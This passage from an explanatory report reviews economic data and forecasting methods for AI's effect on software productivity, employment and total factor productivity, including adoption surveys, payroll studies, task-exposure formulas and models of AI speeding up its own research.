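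A third view is that firms will get more from AI once they reorganise around it. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* predicts that training, better tools and new ways of working will reveal gains that bottlenecks now hide. Earlier computer technology likewise raised productivity only after firms had changed how they worked. He et al. found some support for this view. Developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. Output also rose by 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022, compared with 12 per cent in older ones, though the newer code also uses more modern technology.

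The two sets of developer records give conflicting evidence about what drives later gains. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues saw the effect jump after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and they credit better models more than practice. A study of the other set by He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any new model. But this comparison is weak because few developers were still working without AI by then.

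### What would settle the dispute?

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if coding agents kept improving but firms finished only slightly more work. Engineers would spend a growing share of their time on requirements and checking, and firms that had stopped reading their code would suffer more failures and bring back human review. There may already be signs of such failures. *Agentic Code Review* quotes figures from Faros in which incidents per pull request more than tripled and more code was merged without any review. These figures are weak evidence because Faros sells tools in this market, but they conflict with the stable quality at He and colleagues' company. Records of failures from many firms could show which is more typical.

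If agents can take over review and testing, finished work should start to rise almost as fast as pull requests, even as people read a shrinking share of them, and serious faults should not become more common over the following year or so. A rise in approvals alone wouldn't show that agents can do this work, because a reviewer that approves everything would also clear the queue.

Researchers could test the case for reorganisation by comparing firms that use the same models but organise the work differently. If the case is right, firms that have redesigned their procedures should show larger gains, and those gains should keep growing even in months when no better model is released. New companies, which have no old procedures to replace, should finish more work per engineer than established ones of similar size and type.

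Researchers would need to track use as well as releases in all of these comparisons. If firms release far more software but people don't use more of it, the limit will have moved from engineers to customers, and faster review won't remove it.

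## Which economic data could reveal the progress?

Studies of developers' records take months to complete and cover only software. Statistical agencies, banks and AI companies publish other figures more often, and many of those cover the whole economy. Some of these figures should change within days of a better model's release, and others only after years. Almost all of them also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

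### Prices and spending

The cost of a completed task should move first, because it changes as soon as a developer releases a better or cheaper model:

cost per completed task = (price of one attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an attempt at a repair costs $1 with an old model and succeeds 25 per cent of the time, while an attempt with a new model costs $2 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If an engineer spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the average cost of a working repair falls from ($1 + $5) / 0.25 = $24 to ($2 + $5) / 0.8 = $8.75, even though the price of an attempt doubles. These figures hold only if a second attempt at a failed task is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic.

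No official series records the price of AI. Soto and colleagues left it out of their Federal Reserve list of indicators because large customers often pay private rates. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) built a trial index of AI prices, adjusted for quality. They treat a falling price as a leading indicator that other industries will use more AI. On its own, the index suggests that AI use will spread much more widely in the coming years, but their other estimates suggest that firms have not yet reorganised enough to benefit fully.

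AI prices can also rise while models improve. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips. Together with higher software prices, this raised headline inflation. A forecaster who saw only rising AI prices might think that progress had stalled, when the cause was a chip shortage.

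The next measure is spending on data centres. Companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the US national accounts, investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP.

Such figures, like share prices, reflect what investors expect AI to earn, and those expectations can be wrong. The amounts are also uncertain. Soto and colleagues note that the big technology companies' reported spending includes warehouses of ordinary servers and other non-AI equipment, but leaves out some of the data centres they lease. Official figures for computer investment include office computers. Researchers can estimate the AI share by extending the trend from before 2023 and counting everything above it as AI, but that estimate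 gets less reliable every year. Much of the equipment is also imported, so a dollar of investment adds less than a dollar to US output.

Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, because customers have to pay for AI. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But revenue is price multiplied by use, so a price war could keep it flat while use grew quickly. Revenue also comes from many uses, from homework help to programming, so a forecaster tracking coding would need revenue from coding tools alone.

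### Who uses AI, and for what?

The US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey is the main official record of how many businesses use AI. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses, and each business answers every 12 weeks. Lichtenberg reports that in the latest round, 25.0 per cent of businesses were using AI and 28.2 per cent expected to be using it within six months. Current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier, so they have recently underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI.

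Changes to the survey question make the long-run trend hard to read. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent did. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent (Tabarrok, 2026, in *AI and Employment*). A forecaster who missed the change would think AI use had almost doubled within weeks.

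The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after a presidential order. The survey now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI, and gives more examples, such as coding and pricing (Willison, 2026, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The December reading probably uses this wording. The odd name might lead some businesses to answer no, and the extra examples might prompt others to answer yes.

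Short-term movements can mislead even when the survey question's wording stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use among the largest companies had fallen from about 14 to 12 per cent over the summer, but it rose again afterwards. Under the broader question, these companies' rate rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October.

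Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Ramp, 2026 | Clients of an expenses company that pay for AI | over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% |

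SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from a Stanford economics institute, explains that large firms use AI more, so estimates of AI use depend on whether a survey counts firms or employees. If a town has nine two-person shops and a factory with 182 employees, and only the factory uses AI, then 10 per cent of the town's firms use AI, but the factory employs 91 per cent of the town's workers. Ramp's clients are also more likely than other businesses to be technology firms.

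These percentages don't measure how much people use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives and found that more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but executives averaged only an hour and a half a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of US workers using generative AI has kept rising, while weekly hours of use among those who use it at work have stayed flat.

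Bick and colleagues also showed each worker up to ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which they regularly did with AI. Between August 2025 and May 2026, 78.8 per cent of software developers used generative AI at work. AI use was much lower for any single task, and did not exceed 70 per cent for any task in the survey. Many people who do the same task in the same job still differ in whether they use AI for it.

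AI companies' records are more detailed and more frequent. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the work task they resemble, and software development, technical writing and analysis make up much of the total. But the sorting software usually has no information about the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15 per cent of work in OpenAI's records was classified as editing documents, although only 2.4 per cent of workers have an occupation that lists this as a task. A lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper both count as editing. System design is over-represented in the same way, so some of the apparent software engineering may come from people in other jobs, such as an accountant asking for a short script. Each company's records also cover only its own customers, so they will change if programmers switch to a rival.

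### What companies report about their own work

Software companies can report the share of their code that AI writes. This share should rise quickly as coding models improve, especially at AI companies, which use new models first. But it doesn't distinguish code that AI adds from code that engineers used to write themselves. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and an agent adds 900, the AI share is 90 per cent. The share is the same if the engineer used to write all 1,000 lines and an agent now writes 900 of them, though the engineer's job has changed far more. The share also can't exceed 100 per cent, so it stops being informative once agents write all the code.

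Code per engineer has no such ceiling, but an increase like Anthropic's eightfold one can greatly overstate the growth in finished software. The companies that publish these figures often sell coding tools, and they choose what to count and when to announce it. A regular series with a fixed definition would be more useful to forecasters than occasional figures.

Companies' explanations for layoffs are even less reliable. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, then fell 97 per cent to 1,265 in October. That fall does not reflect a decline in AI's ability to replace workers. SIEPR notes that some companies cut staff to free cash for AI investment, or because they overhired during the pandemic. The counts also miss jobs that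 companies quietly leave unfilled.

### Are developers losing jobs to AI?

Hiring should change before layoffs do, because leaving a post unfilled is easier than dismissing someone. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. They grouped occupations by exposure to AI and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

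By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed group and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in jobs such as home health aide. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from less hiring, not more departures.

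Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) updates these figures monthly and reports substantial declines for several groups, including young software developers and customer service workers. The lab's economists treat young workers in exposed jobs as a possible early warning for everyone else. They also found the largest declines in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI rather than work through them with it.

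The strongest objection to the AI explanation is that hiring in exposed occupations turned down in 2022, when AI models could do little of this work. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates sharply that March, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024, according to SIEPR. That timing fits an AI explanation better, since by then the models were more capable and more people used them.

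Remote work may also have reduced junior hiring, because young employees learn less when their colleagues are at home. The Stanford lab's review cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that remote work could explain the fall, but the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after they account for remote work. The review also cites conflicting evidence from inside firms. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern by age, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI.

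Brynjolfsson and colleagues note further weaknesses in their evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before people widely used generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the change.

SIEPR reports that online job adverts for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations, and that employment in coding-heavy jobs was still growing, though more slowly than before. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

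Both sets of findings can be true. The adverts may be for experienced engineers, and a year of fast growth may be a recovery from an earlier fall. Young workers are also a small group, making up 7.4 per cent of employment in the Stanford lab's sample in 2022. If they were spread across occupations like everyone else, about two-thirds would have been in the more exposed group. A 19 per cent shortfall among those workers would then reduce total employment by only about 0.9 per cent.

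The greater difficulty for someone forecasting AI's coding ability is that developer employment alone can't show how much the tools have improved, because better AI could raise or lower it. If each engineer produces twice as much and customers want 50 per cent more software, firms need 25 per cent fewer engineers. But if cheaper software leads customers to want three times as much, firms need 50 per cent more engineers.

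Exposure is also an imperfect guide to where people use AI. Of the three exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs*, the one that best fits Bick and colleagues' results accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations. It predicts that 61 per cent of customer service representatives use generative AI at work, but only 30 per cent do. A company can still replace these workers with a chatbot they never use, so low use doesn't rule out an effect on their jobs, but it makes the cause of the decline harder to identify.

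### Productivity in exposed industries

If AI is raising national productivity, the gains should appear first in industries such as information, finance, and professional services, where it can help with much of the work. Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in these industries than elsewhere. But it was already growing faster before generative AI, and the gap had not clearly widened by mid-2026. A widening gap would be better evidence of AI's effect than faster growth alone, though something else affecting those industries could also cause it.

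Overall US productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (EIG, 2026). Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because growth picked up when AI investment was still small and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, but thinks AI may be contributing by now. Carollo and colleagues likewise attribute the pickup mostly to earlier causes, and find that AI's effects on employment and productivity are still small.

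The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels tried to estimate its effects indirectly from official figures for each industry. Using their main model, they found that AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

Cloud computing also makes capital harder to measure. The accounts count servers and software as capital when a firm buys them, but usually record a service when the firm rents the same capacity by subscription, so they miss some of the capital it uses. Bontadini and colleagues warn that this makes AI's spread beyond the software industry harder to see.

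### Two dashboards

Soto and colleagues' dashboard showed AI's ability improving quickly and investment booming in July 2026, but little change in productivity or jobs outside a few areas. They call this a buildout phase. They would suspect a wider change if exposed workers' employment shifted for a sustained period, if productivity gains began to accompany investment, or if exposed industries pulled further ahead. The December readings also fit this description, with more spending and adoption but few layoffs that companies attribute to AI.

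The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker*, since renamed the Transformation Tracker, tests whether the United States is approaching a more extreme change, explosive growth, in which machines do so much of the work that the economy no longer depends on human labour to grow. As of May 2026, its 12 indicators stood as follows.

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business assets |
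| Mild | Computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| None | Growth in output; TFP growth; growth in labour productivity; real interest rates; capital's share of spending on electronics, counted along the whole supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy use |

To grade each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened since if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A current reading higher than 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one higher than 80 per cent counts as mild evidence.

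Under this rule, an indicator can score as strong evidence just by continuing an old trend. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were both rising long before generative AI. The lab intends this, because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. A forecaster interested in what recent AI has added should give those two indicators less weight.

Some high scores would also occur by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least the mild category, so on average two or three of the 12 would reach it. Five have done so, but several of them measure overlapping things, such as software's share of different totals, which makes the five high scores weaker evidence than they appear. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

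### Why weak data don't mean weak AI

Bick and colleagues describe AI's effect on national productivity with a simple sum over all the tasks in the economy:

gain in productivity = sum of (task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × gain when they do)

If coding made up 3 per cent of all work, 60 per cent of the people who did it used AI, and AI made them 50 per cent more productive, the national productivity gain would be 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 per cent. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 points a year, which would be hard to detect because growth often varies by more than that from year to year. If better models then doubled the gain for people who used them, the national gain would rise by only another 0.9 points. Review queues and other bottlenecks would reduce both national gains.

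Firms' reports are consistent with such small numbers. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. When the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and 95.7 per cent no change.

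The Census answers include those from businesses that don't use AI. About 18 per cent of businesses used it at the time, so if only they could report an effect, about a quarter of them did. That estimate may be too precise, because when the Bureau asked the same question two years earlier, 5.4 per cent of businesses reported an effect but only about 5 per cent said they used AI. Some of those reporting an effect may have used AI earlier in the six months, or answered incorrectly.

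Delays hide the effect further. According to SIEPR, heavy investment in personal computers in the 1980s did not produce visible gains until the late 1990s. Productivity can even fall at first, while staff spend time reorganising instead of producing. Job losses may take longer to appear. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for recessions to lay off workers displaced by automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, employment could look stable for years and then drop suddenly in a recession that would have cut jobs anyway.

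Flat productivity data are therefore only slight evidence against strong AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at economically useful work. If national productivity would look flat at this stage 80 per cent of the time with strong AI and 95 per cent of the time with weak AI, seeing flat productivity should raise the forecaster's estimate that AI is weak only from 50 to 54 per cent. Direct tests of the models are far more informative about what they can do.

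If most people used AI for many hours a week and firms had reorganised around it, but exposed industries still had not outperformed others after several years, the forecaster should conclude that AI was adding little economic value. This could happen even if AI were able to do the tasks, because people might spend the time they saved checking its work, or nobody might want the extra output.

### Is there a series for strategic planning?

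No official statistic isolates strategic planning. The closest measure is in Bick and colleagues' survey, which groups its tasks into 37 kinds of activity, including developing objectives and strategies. Among workers whose job includes developing business or marketing plans, 52.1 per cent used generative AI for that task, almost twice the 27.8 per cent that exposure scores predicted. Chief executives also used AI at work more than predicted, at 79.7 per cent. The scores seem to have substantially underestimated AI's appeal to people who plan.

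But these figures measure how many people use AI when they plan, not whether their plans are any better. An executive might use it to tidy the wording of a strategy already settled. Repeating the survey would show whether use for planning was spreading, but it could spread just because the tools had become easier to use.

Managers' employment would be an ambiguous measure of AI's planning ability, even though planning is part of their job. If AI planned well, firms might need fewer managers, or they might start more projects and need more managers to run them. Managers also supervise people, so their numbers could fall because coding agents had shrunk their teams.

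Spending on management consultants is more closely related to planning, because firms hire them for advice on strategy and organisation. Bontadini and colleagues treat this spending as an investment in how a firm coordinates its work, although national accounts record much of it as an ordinary expense. A fall could mean that executives were getting the same advice from AI, or only that firms were trying to save money. Spending could also rise even if AI could do much of the consultants' usual work, because firms may hire consultants to help them reorganise around AI.

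Both coding and planning affect the number of new firms. A founder who can build a product with an agent needs less money to start, whatever the quality of the business plan. Business formation also rose as the pandemic eased, before AI could have contributed much. Survival would be a better measure of planning than formation, since a well-planned firm should be more likely to last, but it takes years to observe and depends heavily on the economy.

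A statistical agency could get closer by asking firms whether they use AI to choose investments, markets or products, and then tracking their profits and survival. Comparisons between firms would still be confounded, because more productive firms were already more likely to use AI in Yotzov and colleagues' survey. Comparing each firm with its own earlier record would help, though not as much as a randomised trial.

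## How is a productivity forecast built?

National statistics show little of AI's effect so far, so a productivity forecast for 2035 has to be built from other evidence. Most economists estimate how much of the economy's work AI can do and how much that will save. Other forecasters extend a trend in AI ability, use share prices to infer what investors expect, or model how AI speeds up its own development. Each method's result depends mostly on one or two assumptions.

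### Adding up the savings

Many economists' forecasts start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an industry becomes more productive, the whole economy's TFP rises by the size of the improvement multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For several industries, the effects add up:

TFP growth ≈ sum of (industry's sales / GDP × industry's productivity growth)

Suppose electricity companies' sales equal 2 per cent of GDP, and the companies learn to generate 10 per cent more power from the same inputs. TFP rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 per cent. The forecaster doesn't need to know who uses the electricity, because the sales figure already reflects how much everyone else depends on it.

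The theorem applies to small improvements in an economy where markets work well. After a large improvement, customers change what they buy, so the old sales share is no longer the right weight.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to tasks instead of industries:

TFP gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the cost

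Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's result would be if only that row's input were changed to Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this change |
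|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

The exposed share accounts for 47 per cent of the gap, the share worth automating for 33 per cent, and the cost saving for 17 per cent. These percentages are calculated from the logarithms of the four ratios, which add up instead of multiplying.

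### Where the exposed share comes from

Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, which count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains that both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks, using a list of what models could do at the time, such as summarising medium-length documents. The ratings therefore predate today's agents. A forecast for the 2030s that uses these ratings assumes that AI will still suit roughly the same tasks as in 2023.

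The same ratings can also produce very different headline figures. About 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, but only 19 per cent had jobs in which it could affect at least half. Counting tasks that need extra software can more than double a job's score. Much of the gap between 20 and 60 per cent could therefore come from definitions, and better data on jobs wouldn't remove that part.

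The International Labour Organization built its scores differently, by asking 1,640 workers how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks sampled from a Polish list of 29,753. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on the results to score the remaining tasks.

Murugan and colleagues used these scores to calculate an average for each of 141 countries, and found that it predicted how much people there use AI. A country whose average is 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. However, the share of white-collar workers accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in exposure between countries, so that share alone might have predicted AI use almost as well. The test also did not measure how much time or money AI saves its users.

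Even with perfect exposure scores, Acemoglu's formula would miss bottlenecks such as code review, because it adds up the savings on separate tasks.

### Scenarios instead of one forecast

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September, uses three sets of inputs, for a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario to 2030. According to the MIT Stone Center, AI affects 20 per cent of tasks in the modest scenario and 50 per cent in the extreme one. Between those two scenarios, the share of affected tasks on which people use AI rises from 20 to 60 per cent, and the productivity gain on each from 35 to 123 per cent. The resulting TFP gains over six years are 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario, 3.1 per cent in the substantial one and 13.4 per cent in the extreme one.

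Each extreme input is at most about three and a half times its modest counterpart, but together they make the result 19 times as large. A forecaster who is slightly optimistic about every input will get a very optimistic total.

*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) reports that the same scenarios have GDP growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent a year. A TFP gain of 13.4 per cent spread evenly over six years is only about 2.1 points a year. For GDP growth to reach 15.4 per cent, most of the gain must come late in the period, or firms must add a lot of capital, or both.

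In these calculations, strategic planning is one more set of tasks. If planning made up 1 per cent of all labour costs and AI halved the time it took, the calculated saving would be half a per cent of labour costs. But a good plan is valuable mainly because it directs everyone else's work, and the formula leaves out the value of better decisions. If AI helped the bakery owner see that a second shop would fail, the formula would count the hours saved on writing the plan but not the money the owner kept by not opening the shop.

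### Letting ability grow

Acemoglu takes his average cost saving of 27 per cent from early studies of call-centre staff and writing tasks, and holds it fixed for ten years. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to measure how fast such savings grow as models improve.

More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own profession, such as revising reports on financial expansion or evaluating suppliers' contracts. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person either one of 13 AI models or none. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least five out of seven.

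People with any of the models earned 81 per cent more base pay per minute than people without AI, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Each year of progress in the models was associated with tasks taking 8 per cent less time.

The time trend only just reaches statistical significance. Merali dates the group without AI to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so if that group is part of the fitted line, some of the slope reflects the benefit of having any AI at all. The trend was steeper for analysis and writing, at 10.7 per cent a year. It was 4.8 per cent for "agentic" tasks, such as making a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it, and that figure could be due to chance. Participants used a text-only chatbot with few tools, so these results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

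The 81 per cent may also exaggerate the saving, because it averages each person's pay per minute. Suppose two people are each paid $15 for a task that takes them 20 minutes without AI. With AI, one takes five minutes and the other takes 35. Their total time is still 40 minutes, but the average of their pay per minute rises from $0.75 to $1.71.

### From 26-minute tasks to the whole economy

Merali assumes that the trend continues and takes the fifth year as typical of the next decade. Workers with AI start out 1.813 times as productive as those without it, and five years of 8 per cent time savings raise this to 1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times, a gain of 175 per cent. Merali then adapts Acemoglu's formula:

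0.199 (exposed share) × 1.751 (productivity gain) × 0.57 (labour's share) = 19.9 per cent

This is 30 times Acemoglu's estimate, but better measurement of AI explains only part of the difference. Merali also leaves out Acemoglu's second input, the 23 per cent of exposed tasks that are worth automating, arguing that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. But adopting a model involves other costs besides running it.

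Merali also uses a productivity gain where Acemoglu uses a cost saving. The two are almost equal for small changes, but a worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive has a productivity gain of 175 per cent and saves only 64 per cent of the time. The formula gives 7.2 per cent if the saving replaces the gain, and 1.7 per cent if the 23 per cent is also restored.

The change is too large for Hulten's theorem, so neither version is exactly right. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), in this case between exposed work and everything else:

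growth in output = [s × A^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is exposed work's share of costs and A is how many times as productive it becomes. With A = 2.75, the formula gives these gains:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if AI is used for all exposed tasks | Gain if it is used for 23% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 12% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.6% |

Merali's figure is for an elasticity of two, at which firms and customers would shift their spending strongly towards whatever AI makes cheaper. The rough estimate for the stages of software production was only 0.25.

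A higher elasticity also increases the gain from further progress in AI. If the forecast used the tenth year instead of the fifth, workers would be about 4.2 times as productive. The gain on all exposed tasks would rise from 20 to 36 per cent at an elasticity of two, but only from 8 to 9 per cent at zero.

The experiment gives another reason for caution. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models working alone scored above six out of seven, but people using them averaged about 4.35, no better than people using weaker models. Workers apparently made the best models' answers worse. Better models will raise the quality of work only if people learn to leave good answers alone, or if firms let the models work without human editing.

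Some of the tasks involved writing about strategy, so this method comes a little closer to measuring planning than exposure scores do. However, the graders judged each document soon after it was finished. Nobody carried out the plans, and the trend in time saved doesn't show whether newer models give better advice.

### What share prices imply

A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make, including future profits from AI. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) uses the value of firms to infer how much more productive investors expect software engineers to become.

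A simplified example shows how share prices can carry this information. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and pays its engineers $200 million a year. If investors value a permanent stream of savings at 20 times its yearly amount, the engineers' future pay is a cost of $4 billion. News of better coding tools then makes the company's value rise by $800 million more than that of a similar company without engineers. The implied saving is:

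expected cost saving = rise in value / present value of engineers' pay = 0.8 / 4 = 20 per cent

The same work would cost 80 per cent as much, so investors expect engineers to become 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as productive. By Hulten's theorem, if engineers' pay were 2 per cent of GDP, a 20 per cent saving would raise national total factor productivity by about 0.4 per cent.

The example works only because the company keeps all the savings. If its competitors buy the same tools and cut their prices, customers get the benefit and the share price may not move. If engineers become more valuable and negotiate higher pay, they keep part of the gain. Cheap coding could even reduce a software company's value by making its product easier to copy. In all these cases, a forecaster would underestimate the expected gain in engineers' productivity.

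A simple comparison can also easily overstate the effect of AI coding. Companies with many engineers may also sell AI products or use AI well in other departments, and the comparison would include those profits in that effect. Investors may also be too enthusiastic about technology companies.

Interest rates can change at the same time. If people expect to be much richer, they have less reason to save, which raises interest rates and makes future profits worth less today. In the example, if investors valued the savings at 17 times their yearly amount instead of 20, the company's value would rise by only $680 million, even though engineers' expected productivity was the same.

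Share prices cover years that no experiment can reach. They also, in principle, include the value of better planning, because investors care about a company's profits whatever their source. But they don't separate that value from other gains. If AI improved managers' decisions most at technology companies, a forecaster using this method could mistake the gain for faster coding.

### When AI speeds up its own progress

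The methods described so far take the rate of AI progress as given. Feedback models let that rate change, because AI can do part of the work of improving AI. These models forecast AI capabilities, so a forecaster still has to account for adoption, bottlenecks and demand to estimate productivity.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. The first extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length at which AI could replace a laboratory's whole coding staff. It adjusts the trend because growth in computing power and staff may slow, AI may speed up research, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. The second stage runs until AI matches the best human researchers, and the third follows its progress after that.

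In the first stage, faster coding lets researchers set up more experiments. The effect weakens over time because experiments also need computing power, which doesn't grow just because code is faster to write. After that, progress depends mainly on research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can speed up progress even when computing power is scarce. It will keep doing so only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

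The model has 33 parameters, and many of their values are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the number to eight and drops time horizons altogether. Its central equation can be written as:

growth rate of software efficiency = (people / share of tasks not automated)^α × (computing power)^ζ / (software efficiency)^β

Software efficiency is how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power. METR estimates that it was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. The exponent α sets how much extra labour helps, ζ sets how much extra computing power helps, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. As an illustration, α = 0.225, ζ = 0.675 and β = 0.5 are within METR's ranges.

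When AI automates half of the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.225 = 1.17. Automating 99 per cent of tasks multiplies it by 2.8. Ten times as much computing power multiplies it by 4.7, so in this model computing power matters more than automation for a long time.

Diminishing returns work against both. Once software is 100 times as efficient, the same research effort produces only a tenth of the growth rate, since 100^0.5 = 10. To keep efficiency growing fivefold a year, research effort has to grow by a factor of 5^0.5 = 2.24 a year. METR assumes that until 2029 computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and staff numbers double, which together increase research effort by a factor of 2.23. The existing trend would therefore continue almost exactly without further automation, and automation adds to it. After 2029 both inputs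 grow more slowly, so the trend continues only if automation makes up the difference.

A second equation links ability to automation. It has the same S-shape as METR's time-horizon curve:

automated share / remaining share = (effective computing power / level that automates half)^v

Effective computing power is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. With v = 0.4, going from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes nearly 100,000 times as much effective computing power. If that power grew 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), the increase would take about four and a half years. Across its full range of parameter values, METR gets a median date in 2032 for 99 per cent automation of AI research and development.

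### How far to trust the feedback

METR cautiously assumed that AI never automates every task, that a shortage of one kind of work can't be offset by more of another, and that ability doesn't grow faster than the inputs justify. It also made a less cautious assumption, that computing power can always make up for a shortage of people. The AI Futures model allows less of this substitution.

The date depends most on β and v, for which there is little direct evidence. METR calls its parameter values educated guesses, and it couldn't usefully backtest the model because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The treatment of feedback can change the date substantially. The AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one did, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

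The simple model can also be checked against METR's later estimate that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. With α = 0.225, the model produces that speed-up only if about 93 per cent of research tasks are automated, far above the 25 to 50 per cent that METR assumed for January. Either human effort matters more than this value of α implies, or AI contributed less to the measured acceleration than METR thinks.

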